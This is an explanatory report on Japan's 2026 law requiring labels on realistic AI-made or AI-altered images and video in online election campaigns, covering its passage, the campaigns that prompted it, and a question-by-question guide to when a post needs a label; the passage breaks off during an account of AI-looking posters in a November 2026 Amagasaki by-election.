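# Japan's Labelling Rule for AI Images and Video in Election Campaigns

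## What Japan's parliament decided in July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law on labelling AI images and video in election campaigns. Anyone whose online campaign material includes realistic images or video made or altered by AI must make sure viewers see a notice of this on their screens. The requirement takes effect on 1 March 2027, a few weeks before local elections across the country. It applies to ordinary voters as well as candidates and parties, but there is no penalty for omitting the notice.

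Act No. 58 of 2026 amends two older statutes, one on elections and one on large online services. The internal affairs ministry (総務省), which oversees both elections and telecommunications, has published the act (*公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律*) with an outline (*要綱*) and a one-page summary (*概要*). In July, Jiji Press (*Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation*) and AFP (*Japan tightens social media rules for elections*) reported that AI images and video would have to carry a label. But the requirement exempts minor edits and anything that no viewer would take for real footage, such as illustrations and animation, and it does not cover AI-written text.

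Eleven lawmakers from six parliamentary groups, led by Ichiro Aisawa of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, introduced the bill, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*一般の有権者もメールで選挙運動が可能に 改正公選法、2027年3月1日施行*, 2026). The lower house received it on 24 June, a committee approved it on 25 June, and the full chamber passed it on 26 June. The Japanese Communist Party, which had not sponsored the bill, also voted for it in the lower house. The bill became law when the upper house passed it on 13 July, and it was promulgated on 17 July.

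### The election law and the campaign period

Most of the new rules are in the Public Offices Election Act of 1950. That act combined the election rules for the lower house, the upper house and local government in a single statute, according to the Ichinomiya city election commission's voters' handbook, *これだけは知っておきたい選挙の豆知識* (2023). One amendment therefore changes the rules for both national general elections and village council elections.

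The Ibaraki prefectural election commission's leaflet *選挙運動の規制について* (2025) defines campaigning under Japanese election law as any act that directly or indirectly helps to win votes in a particular election in order to get a particular candidate elected. People may campaign only from the day the election is officially announced, when candidates file their papers, to the day before voting. This period lasts 12 days for the lower house, 17 for the upper house and for governors, nine for prefectural assemblies, and seven for city mayors and councils, according to the city of Kariya's guide *選挙運動について*.

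Asking for votes before an election is announced is a crime. In a leaflet on an earlier reform, in 2013, the city of Tochigi (栃木市) gave the penalty as up to a year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, with suspension of the right to vote and to stand for office. According to Kariya, would-be candidates may still sound out their support, seek a party's endorsement, have their posters printed and carry on "political activity" such as publicising policies before the announcement. Whether an activity counts as campaigning depends on its timing and manner as a whole.

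These limits matter because the labelling duty applies to campaign material. An AI video that presents a mayor's policies in January without asking for votes is ordinarily political activity and needs no label under this law. If the same video asks people to vote for her, it is illegal in January even with a label, but legal with one once the campaign period opens. The duty covers opposing material, which aims only to keep a candidate from being elected, for slightly longer, from the official announcement through voting day.

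The election law regulates "documents and pictures" (文書図画), which Ibaraki's commission describes as thoughts expressed in writing or images on an object, more or less permanently. The courts have held that this includes text on a computer screen. The law permitted only certain kinds of campaign literature, with limits on such things as format and number. Websites were not a permitted kind, so they could not be used for campaigning.

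### Online campaigning since 2013

For years, candidates and parties had to stop updating their websites, blogs and social media accounts just as a campaign began. The Diet ended this restriction with a reform that it passed on 19 April 2013 and that took effect on 26 May. A cross-party council described the problem in its guidelines to the reform, *改正公職選挙法（インターネット選挙運動解禁）ガイドライン* (2013). In a notice to prefectural governors, *公職選挙法の一部を改正する法律の施行について（通知）* (2013), the internal affairs minister said the reform aimed to provide fuller information about candidates during the campaign and widen political participation.

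The reform let almost everyone campaign on websites, blogs, social networks, video-sharing services and live streams, and on whatever new services might come along later. Voters could now post in support of a candidate. Several older restrictions stayed, and most still apply:

- People below the minimum age may not campaign at all. The limit was 20 in 2013 and is now 18.
- Nobody may print out a candidate's web page or online leaflet and hand it round.
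- Nobody may put up new campaign posts on voting day, although earlier posts may stay online.
- Paid online advertising that names a candidate or party for campaign purposes remains illegal.

Under separate rules for e-mail, only candidates and parties could use it to ask for votes. They could write only to people who had supplied their own addresses and who either had agreed to such messages or were regular readers of a political newsletter and had not refused them. The cross-party council gave three reasons for not letting voters campaign by e-mail. First, e-mail is hard for outsiders to see, which makes it convenient for smears and impersonation. Second, the rules on recipients were so intricate that ordinary voters might break them, get a criminal record and lose the right to vote. Third, malicious messages, such as ones carrying viruses, could burden recipients.

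Voters could lawfully urge friends to support a candidate through LINE or Facebook's message function, because the law classed those services with websites. It was an offence to send the same appeal by e-mail or to forward an e-mail from a candidate.

The 2013 reform also supplied a model for the AI label. Since then, anyone who posts campaign material or opposing material on the web has had to show an e-mail address or other means of contact, so that people who object to the content can reply. They must make this information appear correctly on the screen of the recipient's device, but there is no penalty if they don't. The 2026 act uses almost the same words for the AI notice and also sets no penalty.

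The upper house election of 21 July 2013 was the first national vote under the reform, and it disappointed those who had hoped for a more engaged electorate. Okamoto, Ishibashi and Wakisaka (2015), in *ネット選挙解禁の効果を検証する*, write that newspapers afterwards called online campaigning a letdown and a misfire, and that polls generally found that few people had looked up election information online.

### What the amending act changes

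The labelling duty is the new Article 142-5 of the election law. That number already belongs to the rule on contact details for opposing material, so anyone who looks up Article 142-5 before March may find that rule instead. The contact details rule moves to Article 142-4.

A second addition, a new first paragraph in Article 142-7, prohibits people who use the internet in connection with an election from damaging its fairness by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about a candidate. This is firmer than the article's 2013 text, under which people should try to use the internet properly and not harm the election's fairness by, for example, maliciously slandering candidates. The new paragraph has no penalty of its own either, although a separate, older offence covers some false statements about candidates.

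The amending act deletes the special rules for campaign e-mail and puts it under the same rules as websites and social media. This is the change most voters are likely to notice. The table shows the difference, based on a comparison by 日本時事新聞.

| | Elections under the old rules | Elections under the new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may campaign by e-mail | Candidates and parties | Anyone who may campaign at all |
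| Recipient's prior consent | Needed, with an exception for newsletter readers who do not object | No rule |
| Records of consent | Sender must keep them | No rule |
| Details of the sender | Name and an address for refusals, among other items | An e-mail address or other contact |

Until the change takes effect, a voter who sends a campaign e-mail risks up to two years' imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. A supplementary article in the 2013 reform pointed towards letting everyone send campaign e-mail by the second national election after the reform took effect, but the Diet took 13 years to allow this.

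The e-mail change also widens the labelling duty, which applies to material distributed by "methods using the internet". The election law defines that phrase as any electronic transmission, other than broadcasting, that puts text or pictures on the recipient's screen. The 2013 guidelines counted even office networks and infrared links between devices. Now that the law treats e-mail the same way, a voter who e-mails thirty friends a realistic AI picture of a candidate, with a request to vote for him, has to label it just as she would if she posted it on a public account.

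The last main change is to the Information Distribution Platform Act. Large online platforms designated by the internal affairs minister under the act must take measures to reduce the harm from information that could damage the fairness of an election. The minister sets guidelines for those measures, and the companies must publish a yearly account of what they have done.

The act closes by calling for further study of internet voting for Japanese citizens abroad and of how to deal with people who disrupt candidates' street speeches. It schedules the review of internet voting for about a year after promulgation, around July 2027, but sets no deadline for the study of speech disruption.

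### Which elections the new rules cover

The act takes effect on Monday 1 March 2027. Under its supplementary Article 2, the changes to the election law apply to elections officially announced on or after that date. If an election is announced earlier, the old rules apply throughout, even if people vote after 1 March.

The date of an election's official announcement determines which rules apply. If a city announces its mayoral election on Sunday 28 February and votes on 7 March, the old rules govern the whole campaign, even though six of its seven days fall in March. Nobody has to label an AI video of a candidate, but a resident who e-mails a neighbour on 3 March to ask for her vote still commits an offence, because the act preserves the old penalties for such elections. If a neighbouring city announces its own election on 7 March, its residents must label such videos and may send such e-mails.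 People in the two cities could therefore be following different rules for about a week in early March.

The platform duty starts on 1 March for every designated platform, even if an election is under way, because Supplementary Article 2 covers only the changes to the election law. In the example, a large social media company would have to act against harmful election information during the first city's campaign, while the people posting there would have no labelling duty. Under the act, the minister can issue the guidelines before March, and platforms that are already designated remain so without a new procedure.

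The first large test of the AI rules will be the unified local elections. Every four years since 1947, the Diet has passed a special law that puts many local elections on common dates, to save money and raise public interest. When lawmakers approved the AI rules in July, they expected the next round in April 2027, but the dates were not yet set. On 11 November 2026, the upper house approved the special law by 243 votes to none, which set voting for Sunday 11 April and Sunday 25 April (日本時事新聞, *統一地方選の期日特例法が成立 4月11日・25日投票に*, 2026).

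| Election | Official announcement | Voting day | Campaign period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefectural governors | 25 March | 11 April | 17 days |
| Mayors of ordinance-designated major cities | 28 March | 11 April | 14 days |
| Assemblies of prefectures and of those major cities | 2 April | 11 April | 9 days |
| Mayors and assemblies of other cities and of special wards | 18 April | 25 April | 7 days |
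| Mayors and assemblies of towns and villages | 20 April | 25 April | 5 days |

All of these announcements fall after 1 March, so the new rules apply to the whole round. It opens with the governors' races, which include contests in Hokkaido, Kanagawa, Osaka, Nara, Tottori, Shimane, Tokushima and Oita, according to Jiji Press in *Japan's 2027 Unified Local Elections Set for April 11, 25* (2026). A local election outside the unified schedule could come under the rules earlier in March.

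The government expects about 1,000 elections in all. The number is not yet final, because local election commissions may add mayoral and governors' elections for terms that end between 1 and 10 June. Commissions in the major cities have until 10 January to decide, and those in other municipalities have until 24 January.

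## The election campaigns and party talks that led to the law

The law grew out of an argument about rumours on social media. 竜門 (2026), in *選挙SNS法案13日成立へ 24年兵庫県知事選など発端に議論 偽情報規制、AI表示義務化 参院政治改革特別委*, traced the debate to the Hyogo governor's election of November 2024 and other races. The best-documented AI videos appeared later, in the lower house election of February 2026. The ruling party held a leadership contest between those two elections, and an allegation about smear videos in that contest was still unresolved in July 2026.

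### Rumours in the 2024 Hyogo governor's election

Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe, held the election after its assembly unanimously passed a no-confidence motion against the governor, Motohiko Saito. A senior official had accused him of bullying staff, among other things. Saito stood again and won. During the campaign, people online claimed the bullying had never happened. They also spread false rumours about his main rival, Kazumi Inamura, including one that she would give foreign residents the vote. Takashi Tachibana, who leads a small party, entered the race and used his speeches and videos to support Saito.

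These were mostly ordinary rumours and partisan claims that needed no AI, so a label on AI images would have made little difference in Hyogo. 竜門 likewise said the bill targeted the harm to elections from rumours and false or misleading information on social media.

The closest thing to a measured effect is an exit poll by NHK, the public broadcaster, which asked people what they had relied on most in deciding how to vote. Social media and video sites came first with 30%, ahead of newspapers and television with 24% each. Yoshihiro Sasada, in *変わるテレビの選挙報道*, cites the poll among several events of 2024 that called the established media's election coverage into question. But the poll recorded only where voters thought they had got their information, not how many had believed something false or would otherwise have voted differently.

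Two of Sasada's other examples involved neither rumours nor AI. In the Tokyo governor's election, most media expected a contest between the incumbent, Yuriko Koike, and Renho, a well-known opposition politician, but Shinji Ishimaru came second. He won 1,658,363 votes to Renho's 1,283,262 after short clips of his street speeches spread on social media and video sites. Such clips can mislead by leaving out context, but they are cut from real footage. In a lower house by-election in Tokyo's 15th district, members of a group called Tsubasa no To drowned out rivals' speeches and chased their campaign cars. The 2026 act calls for a study of this kind of disruption to street speeches.

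### The allegation about the 2025 leadership contest

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) elected Sanae Takaichi as its leader in October 2025, and she became prime minister later that month. In 2026 opposition parties questioned her over an allegation about smear videos in the leadership contest. On 10 July, Taku Yamazoe of the Communist Party told an upper house committee that the matter could not be overlooked and demanded a full explanation, according to the party newspaper Akahata in *選挙ＳＮＳ規制へ* (2026).

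Far less is on record about these videos than about the other two cases. Akahata did not describe them or say who made them or how many views they received, and it offered no evidence that they had affected the result. It called them "smear videos", while the news site J-CAST, in *「選管、警察や事業者などが連携する枠組みが必要」* (2026), called them "fake videos", but either kind can be made with or without AI.

The new rules, including the labelling duty, would not apply to a similar party leadership contest in future, because the election law covers only public elections.

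The allegation may still have influenced the bill. Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor who sits on an internal affairs ministry study group, told J-CAST that detailed talks would have taken time and could have spilled over into the suspicions about the prime minister. But with local elections approaching and the governors pressing for action, he said, the parties also had to do something. He thought the result felt very much like a stopgap. Kawamura was interpreting the talks as an informed outsider, not as a participant.

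He also said the bill lacked a standard for what counts as false, and that without one, platforms would struggle to explain why they treat one politician's video as fake but not another's. He expected Japanese companies and foreign ones such as Google and X to disagree about what measures were necessary.

### AI videos in the February 2026 election

Takaichi called a snap lower house election for 8 February 2026. On 28 January, the day after its official announcement, someone posted a video on X in which elderly women, none of them real, took turns speaking into a microphone. One asked whether people had heard "Sanae-chan's" speech and said it had moved her. Another said they must all help clear the path Takaichi wanted to take. By 4 February the video had 1.84 million views and more than 20,000 likes, according to J-CAST's *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか* (2026), which drew on an Asahi newspaper report.

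The original video carried a notice that AI had made it. By 3 February that version had disappeared, and a copy without the notice was circulating. J-CAST reported a single view count, so it is unclear how many people saw the video without the notice.

This video featured invented supporters of a candidate and did not smear anyone. It may not have contained any false statement about her, so the act's new ban on publishing falsehoods about candidates might not cover it. A labelling rule, however, can cover flattering fabrications as well as hostile ones.

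The other widely seen example made fun of the opposition. In late January, a fake version of an official Centrist Reform Alliance election broadcast spread on X. In it, the party's two leaders knocked over their desk and began dancing with fans in their hands. The video drew more than a million views in a day, but many viewers may have taken it for a joke. J-CAST did not identify the maker of either video or report any measurement of their effect on votes.

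A much bigger argument about online video in that election was over advertising, not AI. A YouTube video from the LDP featuring Takaichi passed 100 million views in a short time, and critics asked how many of those views came from advertising the party had paid for. The two AI videos together had less than 3% as many views when the reported counts were taken. Parties may pay for online advertisements that link to their own campaign websites, an exception to the general ban on paid campaign advertising.

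JCA-NET's *Views on the February 2026 House of Representatives Election and Social Media* (2026) argued that the LDP's video had probably helped the party turn views into votes. JCA-NET, which campaigns for communication rights, had no data on what the party spent but guessed that such a campaign could cost hundreds of millions of yen. The LDP won by a landslide, but the result alone does not show what the video contributed. JCA-NET also cautioned against overestimating social media, citing a survey on the 2024 lower house election in which people found television, newspapers and official election materials more credible.

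### How much of the problem involved AI

The record of AI-generated smears before the law is mixed. The problems in Hyogo mainly involved rumours, the claims about the leadership contest are allegations, and one of the two prominent AI videos of February 2026 praised its subject. Some foreign coverage nonetheless centred on AI. The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) presented the law as a response to concern about AI-generated smear campaigns as well as false information.

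None of these cases yields a percentage for AI fabrication, rumour or misleading clips. Views of individual videos cannot supply one, because nobody knows the total they belong to. A more systematic count exists for the Okinawa governor's election, which took place after the law passed and so could not have influenced it. Six regional newspapers worked on it at the invitation of the Ryukyu Shimpo, with help in collecting data from Yuya Shibuya of the University of Tokyo. The fact-checker Daisuke Furuta summarised the results, as set out by Furuta (2026), in *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか*:

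- Between the official announcement and the close of voting, people uploaded 7,819 YouTube videos about the election, which drew about 183 million views.
- The official accounts of the two main candidates, Denny Tamaki and Genta Koja, received about 1.5% of those views.
- Of the 100 most-viewed videos, 60 were negative about Tamaki and none were positive about him. None were negative about Koja.

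Those figures show a strong slant, but they do not separate true videos from false ones, since a hostile video can be accurate, or AI-made videos from camera footage. Such counts are also becoming harder to make. Furuta noted that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track posts, in August 2024, and that data from X has become very expensive.

### What the prefectural governors asked for

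Prefectural governors run for office under the same election law, so they too had reason to want new rules. In October 2025 the National Governors' Association set up a study group on local self-government and democracy, which examined online campaigning along with the rest of the electoral system. The group completed a report in April 2026, and the governors then asked the national government for new regulation of social media use in elections and a way to stop false information from spreading.

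On the day the law passed, the association's chair, Governor Shuichi Abe of Nagano, thanked lawmakers for following the main aim of that request. His statement, *公職選挙法の一部を改正する法律等の成立を受けて* (2026), listed false information, fake videos that mislead voters, and widespread abuse as problems. He asked the government to consider further measures once it had seen how the new rules worked.

The governors also asked for changes beyond social media. They wanted to lower the minimum age for candidates, return local elections to common dates or concentrate them in set periods, and end the upper house constituencies that combine two prefectures.

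### From the May agreement to the bill

Ichiro Aisawa of the LDP chaired the cross-party council that negotiated the changes. The parties agreed on the main points in late May and had a bill before the Diet four weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 May | Cross-party agreement | Support for AI labels; no decision on penalties |
| 12 June | Jiji Press report on a draft outline | Duties for users and platforms |
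| 23 June | Further cross-party agreement | Plan for a committee vote two days later |
| 24 June | Submission to the lower house | Six parties as sponsors |
| 25 June | Lower house committee vote | Unanimous approval |
| 26 June | Lower house plenary vote | Approval by a majority |
| 10 July | Upper house committee vote | Approval by a majority |
| 13 July | Upper house plenary vote | Passage into law |

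The May agreement already contained the core of the labelling duty and the exemption for images that are clearly AI-made, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections*. The parties also agreed to the ban on falsehoods and the duty for large platforms, but were still considering what to do about people who disrupt campaigns by shouting.

The council had a rough outline of the amendments by 12 June, when Jiji Press reported on it. According to Jiji Press, the outline would have platforms report to the government once a year, whereas the act requires them to publish the information. The outline referred to images and videos "created" with AI, while the final duty also covers those altered by AI.

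The six sponsoring parties were the ruling LDP and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, and four opposition parties: the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai. Jiji Press' *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use* (2026) wrongly reported that platform operators would have to label AI images. The duty falls on users who distribute the material, as Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections* (2026) correctly reported two days later.

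The bill set no penalty for a missing label. According to Furuta, Aisawa told the Diet that platforms would choose their own measures without facing penalties or administrative orders, because the sponsors wanted to give freedom of expression the greatest possible weight.

### The votes and the Communist Party's reservations

The lower house committee approved the bills unanimously and attached a resolution calling on the internal affairs minister to give specific examples of what platforms should do, according to Jiji Press' *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use*. The examples included detecting AI-generated content and telling users about it, suspending payments to people who post, and giving priority to reliable sources such as official websites.

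The lower house committee approved the bill unanimously, but some members did not support it in later votes. Jiji Press reported that the full lower house approved it by a majority the next day, and Akahata reported that the upper house committee also approved it by a majority. Neither named the opponents or gave their reasons. The dissent in the lower house probably came from members who were not on the committee.

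The Communist Party voted for the bill in both houses' committees despite several objections. It mainly argued that Japan restricts ordinary campaigning too tightly. Tetsuya Shiokawa told the lower house committee that false claims stay online while the election law limits candidates' chances to answer them in person, according to Akahata's *選挙ＳＮＳ規制法案可決* (2026). He proposed bringing back public meetings at which rival candidates speak, easing the rules on debates and leaflets, and ending the ban on door-to-door canvassing. Yamazoe made much the same argument in the upper house and called for fact-checking to give voters better information.

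Shiokawa also worried that the ban on publishing falsehoods, even without a penalty, would discourage voters from campaigning. He objected to letting a minister write guidelines that touch on campaign content. Eikei Suzuki, an LDP sponsor of the bill, replied that the cross-party council would discuss the guidelines first and that the minister would base them on what the council agreed.

In the upper house committee, Yamazoe asked whether the measures required of platforms could include limits on paying people based on their posts' views. He argued that such limits would not restrict campaigning itself. According to Akahata, Suzuki did not commit himself and said the parties would discuss what to put in the guidelines. The council still had to hold those discussions when the upper house passed the bill three days later.

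## Deciding whether a post needs a label

The amending act sets out the whole labelling duty in one sentence, with two exemptions in brackets. That sentence breaks down into six questions, and a post needs a label only if the answer to all six is yes.

| Question | Words of Article 142-5, in translation |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Is it an image or video? | "an image or video" (画像又は映像) |
| 2. Did someone make or alter it with AI? | "created or altered using AI-related technology" |
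| 3. Is it more than a minor alteration? | Exempt if the alteration is "minor in light of socially accepted ideas" |
| 4. Could people take it for a real photograph or real footage? | Exempt if there is "no risk of being mistaken for something actually filmed" |
| 5. Is it campaign material, or opposing material sent in the set period? | "used for election campaigning", or "used for activities to prevent election" and sent between the official announcement and voting day |
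| 6. Does someone distribute it online? | "a person who distributes" it "by methods using the internet" |

The act defines few of these terms. On 27 July 2026 an official told a study group that the internal affairs ministry would explain the act to the public before it took effect, according to the minutes in 総務省's *デジタル空間における情報流通の諸課題への対処に関する検討会（第13回）* (2026). The ministry addressed its October draft guidelines to large platforms, as 日本時事新聞 reported, not to the people who post. The cross-party council's 2013 guidelines give worked answers for terms that the act shares with the 2013 reform, such as "distribute" and "campaigning". But they explain the rules on contact details and e-mail and were written 13 years before the AI label, so their answers apply only by analogy.

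### Is it an image or video?

The duty does not cover text or sound. A candidate can have AI write her whole manifesto, or every post on her account, without labelling anything. An audio clip in a cloned voice also needs no label if it has no pictures, even though it may deceive people as effectively as a fake video.

The duty applies to any campaign material that contains such an image, even if the image is only a small part of it. For example, an online leaflet with ten paragraphs of text and one realistic AI photograph needs a notice about the photograph.

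It is less clear whether real footage with a cloned voice needs a label. Suppose someone adds an AI imitation of a candidate's voice, promising to close a hospital, to genuine video of her at a rally. If the software also moves her lips to match, it has altered the picture and the duty to label applies. If it leaves every frame untouched, the answer depends on whether a "video" (映像) includes its soundtrack, and the act does not define the word. The exemption for things that nobody would think were "actually filmed" suggests that lawmakers were thinking of the picture. But people ordinarily think of a video as picture and sound together, and anyone who watched this one would wrongly believe that a camera had recorded her promise. Labelling it is safer, but the wording does not clearly require it.

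### Did someone make or alter it with AI?

Article 142-5 takes its definition of "AI-related technology" from Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's framework law on developing and using AI. The definition covers technology that artificially stands in for human cognition, inference and judgement, as well as information systems that use such technology to process an input and produce an output. It is not limited to generative AI and does not list products.

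Many everyday editing tools therefore probably qualify. In 関西テレビ's *「AIで。（顔写真は）イメージです」物議醸した兵庫・尼崎市議補欠選挙のポスター*, an employee of an election poster company removed the reflection of a fluorescent light from a candidate's glasses and explained that the application used AI to do it. People may not know that their phone or photo app has used AI on their pictures. The definition is so broad that mostly the exemptions keep ordinary photographs from needing a label.

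The rule does not cover deception that doesn't involve AI, however false the post is. A campaign worker who pastes extra people into a crowd by hand, using software without AI, does not need to add a label. Someone who posts real footage of a riot abroad and claims that it shows a rival's supporters does not need one either. Such posts may still break other rules.

AI can also help with a video without making any of its pictures. If AI writes a script and a crew films actors performing it, the video needs no label because viewers are right to think that a camera recorded the scene. The act does not settle whether using AI to choose and cut clips from a long speech counts as altering the video. The cuts change the video and may change what the speaker seems to mean, but each frame remains as the camera recorded it.

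The duty does not depend on whether anyone else can tell that AI was involved, which is often difficult.

### Is it more than a minor alteration?

This exemption covers alterations only. Someone who generates a complete picture cannot rely on it, however harmless the picture is.

The act's standard is "socially accepted ideas" (社会通念), a phrase Japanese lawyers use for the common sense of people in general. This standard can change with people's habits, but it doesn't give candidates a list of permitted edits. The ministry's one-page summary repeats the exemption without giving an example.

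One poster company's practice is some evidence of what people in the trade regard as normal retouching, though it is not a legal standard. The company, which appeared in the television report, has worked on more than 1,000 elections, according to 関西テレビ. It starts from a real photograph, brightens the skin and removes moles. It uses AI only for corrections of this kind and wrote its own guidelines on the subject in November 2026. The head of the company said that using AI to produce an entirely different face went far beyond correction.

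Many edits fall between removing a mole and inventing a face. One could judge them by how much of the picture changes or by how much its meaning changes. The act's phrase "the content of the alteration" (改変の内容) fits the second approach better. Swapping one word on a protester's placard alters a tiny area but can reverse the message. Replacing an untidy office wall with plain blue may alter half the picture without changing what voters learn about the candidate. But if the new background is a flooded street or a cheering crowd, the picture shows her somewhere she was not.

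By that reasoning, sharpening an old photograph or blurring the faces of passers-by is probably minor. Making a candidate look 20 years younger could be judged minor or not, because voters are used to flattering portraits but may also care about a candidate's age and health.

A candidate who is unsure whether an AI-altered picture needs a label can add one, since the label would be true either way. But labelling genuine footage of a rival as AI-made would be a false statement, and the new ban on distorting facts about candidates could cover it.

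### Could people take it for a real photograph or real footage?

The ministry's summary gives illustrations and animation as examples of images that nobody would mistake for something filmed. The Japanese word for "filmed" here, 撮影, includes taking photographs. An anime-style portrait, a watercolour, a bar chart or a campaign mascot therefore needs no label, even if everyone assumes a human artist drew it, because the test is whether people would think the image was captured with a camera.

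An image's accuracy also does not affect whether it needs a label. A realistic AI reconstruction of a flood needs one even if the flood happened and the water reached exactly the height shown. A cartoon that falsely shows the mayor stealing money does not, although she may have a claim for defamation.

The final wording is strict, because it exempts an image only if there is no risk of a mistake. It does not specify whose mistake counts. A picture that looks artificial to someone studying it on a large monitor may fool someone scrolling past it on a phone.

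The rule has no separate exemption for parody. A photorealistic video of a party leader riding a dragon over the Diet building needs no label because nobody would believe it, whether or not it is funny. The fake party broadcast of early 2026 is harder to judge. Many viewers may have understood the joke, but it showed people knocking over desks and dancing, which could really happen, and a short extract could have looked like a real broadcast that had gone wrong. A similar video made to take votes away from the party in a 2027 election would probably need a label.

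The rule's wording is a poor fit for forged documents. An AI-made screenshot of a post that a rival never wrote is an image and can do real damage, but people do not usually think of a screenshot as something filmed. The labelling duty plainly applies, however, to an AI-made image that looks like a photograph of a handwritten letter on a desk.

### Is it campaign material or opposing material?

This step excludes much political content, because its purpose is not to get a particular candidate elected or defeated. According to the 2013 guidelines, an attack on one candidate counts as campaigning if its purpose is to help another. If its only purpose is to make the candidate lose, it is opposing activity, a distinction that goes back to a 1930 ruling by Japan's highest court of the time. A fake video of a mayor could therefore be campaign material if her rival's staff post it, but opposing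 material if an angry resident does. The guidelines classify a post by its purpose even in a two-candidate race, where damaging one candidate inevitably helps the other.

The council wrote that a post that is only ordinary commentary is generally neither campaigning nor opposing activity. A resident who uses a realistic AI picture of a crumbling bridge to complain about public spending, without trying to get anyone elected or defeated, does not need to label it, even during a campaign. But calling a post "just my opinion" does not settle its purpose. If the picture shows a candidate's face beside the bridge two days before the vote, people may reasonably infer that the post is about the election.

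Both campaign material and opposing material need labels during the campaign period, so the difference between them matters mainly before the announcement and on voting day.

| Realistic AI image posted as | Before the official announcement | From the announcement to the day before voting | On voting day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign material | Illegal | Label needed | New posts illegal |
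| Opposing material | No label needed | Label needed | Label needed |
| General comment or ordinary political activity | No label needed | No label needed | No label needed |

The rule in the opposing material row has a gap. Someone who wants to ruin a candidate's chances can publish an unlabelled fake the day before the official announcement. If it then spreads on its own during the campaign, it is unclear whether the original poster has to label it. The act covers opposing material "distributed" in the set period. The election law forbids new campaign posts on voting day but lets earlier ones stay online, which suggests that distribution means the act of posting, not the time the post stays up. On that reading, only people who repost the fake after the announcement would have to label it.

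On 15 July 2026, two days after the act passed, members of the Kobe city election commission asked staff how to understand one of these categories, opposing activity. The commission's summary of the meeting lists the question without the answer.

### Does someone distribute it online?

Social media, websites, messaging apps and e-mail all count as "methods using the internet", but printed posters, leaflets put in letterboxes and television broadcasts do not. Because the rule depends on how an image or video is delivered, the same picture can need a label in one place and not in another. Under the 2013 guidelines, putting an image of a poster or leaflet on a website counts as distributing it by internet. The guidelines also allow people to put candidates' official television broadcasts online if the broadcaster agrees. If such a broadcast contained a realistic AI scene, it would need a label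 on YouTube but not on television.

The duty falls on "a person who distributes" the material. The governors' statement on the act's passage described the duty as a responsibility of social media users, but the wording also covers someone who runs a website or sends an email. It does not cover a designer who makes an AI video for a campaign but doesn't publish it. The campaign that uploads the video has to label it.

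The person who publishes a post is often acting for someone else. The 2013 guidelines to the old e-mail rules treated a candidate as the sender when secretaries, relatives or friends did the necessary work on her instructions, as her "hands and feet", and a party as the sender when its staff carried out a party decision. If the same approach applies to AI images, a candidate cannot pass the labelling duty to the volunteer who runs her account.

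#### Reposts

The closest guidance on reposts concerns forwarded e-mail, where responsibility depends on who decided to send the material on. Under the 2013 guidelines, forwarding a campaign e-mail is generally a new act of distribution, so the forwarder must meet the requirements as a new sender. But if a social media message goes automatically to the recipient's own e-mail address, the original sender is not responsible for sending an e-mail, because the recipient chose that setting.

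A voter who reposts a video also decides to send it on, so by analogy she is probably a distributor. The case is clearest when she downloads the video and uploads a copy. In February 2026, a copy of an AI video showing elderly women praising Sanae Takaichi circulated without the original's AI notice. Under the new rule, a person who uploaded such a copy to win votes would have to label it, whether or not the original was labelled.

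The repost button complicates the analogy because it usually displays the original post instead of creating a copy. If the original has a visible notice, people who see the repost will see the notice too, and the voter has nothing to add. If it has none, she cannot edit the original and would have to put the notice in her own comment. She could argue that merely pointing to someone else's post is not distributing it, but the e-mail guidance makes that a risky assumption.

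Article 142-5 also has no requirement that the distributor know AI was involved, so, read literally, it applies to a voter who believes the video is real. She could hardly comply, and the lack of a penalty may be the main reason this causes her little trouble.

#### Posts from abroad

The 2013 guidelines confirm that foreign nationals may campaign in Japanese elections, and Article 142-5 applies regardless of nationality. A foreign resident of Osaka who posts a realistic AI video for a candidate therefore has to label it.

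Whether the article covers posts made from another country is less certain. It depends partly on what appears on the recipient's screen, which may well be in Japan, but the article neither exempts senders overseas nor expressly extends to conduct abroad. A Japanese voter on holiday in Hawaii would be sensible to add the label. For an anonymous account run by a foreign government, the legal answer would make little practical difference, since there is no penalty.

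### Common cases

The cases below assume that the new rules cover the election and that someone posts the material online during the campaign period to win votes, except where the table gives other facts.

| Case | Label? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A candidate's real portrait, brightened with AI | Probably not | Ordinary retouching is likely to be minor. |
| A real photograph of a rally, with several hundred people added by AI | Yes | The extra people change what the photograph tells voters about her support. |
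| A candidate drawn by AI as an anime character | No | Nobody would take the drawing for a photograph. |
| A realistic fake interview in which a rival admits taking bribes | Yes | It looks like real footage. A label would not make the false accusation lawful. |
| A voter's repost of an unlabelled AI video, with the comment "Vote for her" | Probably | Forwarding campaign e-mail counts as distribution, and a repost is similar. |
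| A speech written by AI and read on camera by the candidate | No | The text is exempt and the footage is real. |
| The same speech delivered by a realistic AI double of the candidate | Yes | AI made the picture, even if she approved every word. |
| A parody of a rival, made to cost him votes | Depends on its realism | A cartoon or an impossible scene is exempt. A believable scene is not, even if it is a joke. |
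| A printed poster with a realistic AI face, on an official poster board | No | Nobody is distributing it online. |
| The candidate's own post showing that poster | Yes | Putting a poster image online is internet distribution. |
| Real footage of a candidate with a cloned voice and no change to the picture | Unclear | The act does not define whether a video includes its soundtrack. |
| A real photograph from 2019, presented as last night's rally | No | The claim is false, but AI did not make or alter the photograph. |

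### The Amagasaki posters

A November 2026 by-election in Amagasaki, Hyogo, shows how a striking use of AI can fall outside the duty. Twelve candidates were running for one city council seat. Three days before the vote, 神戸新聞's *AIが作成?写真は別人?選挙ポスター複数掲示* (2026) reported that several posters showed people who appeared to be AI-generated. The city's election commission said at least one picture looked nothing like the candidate.

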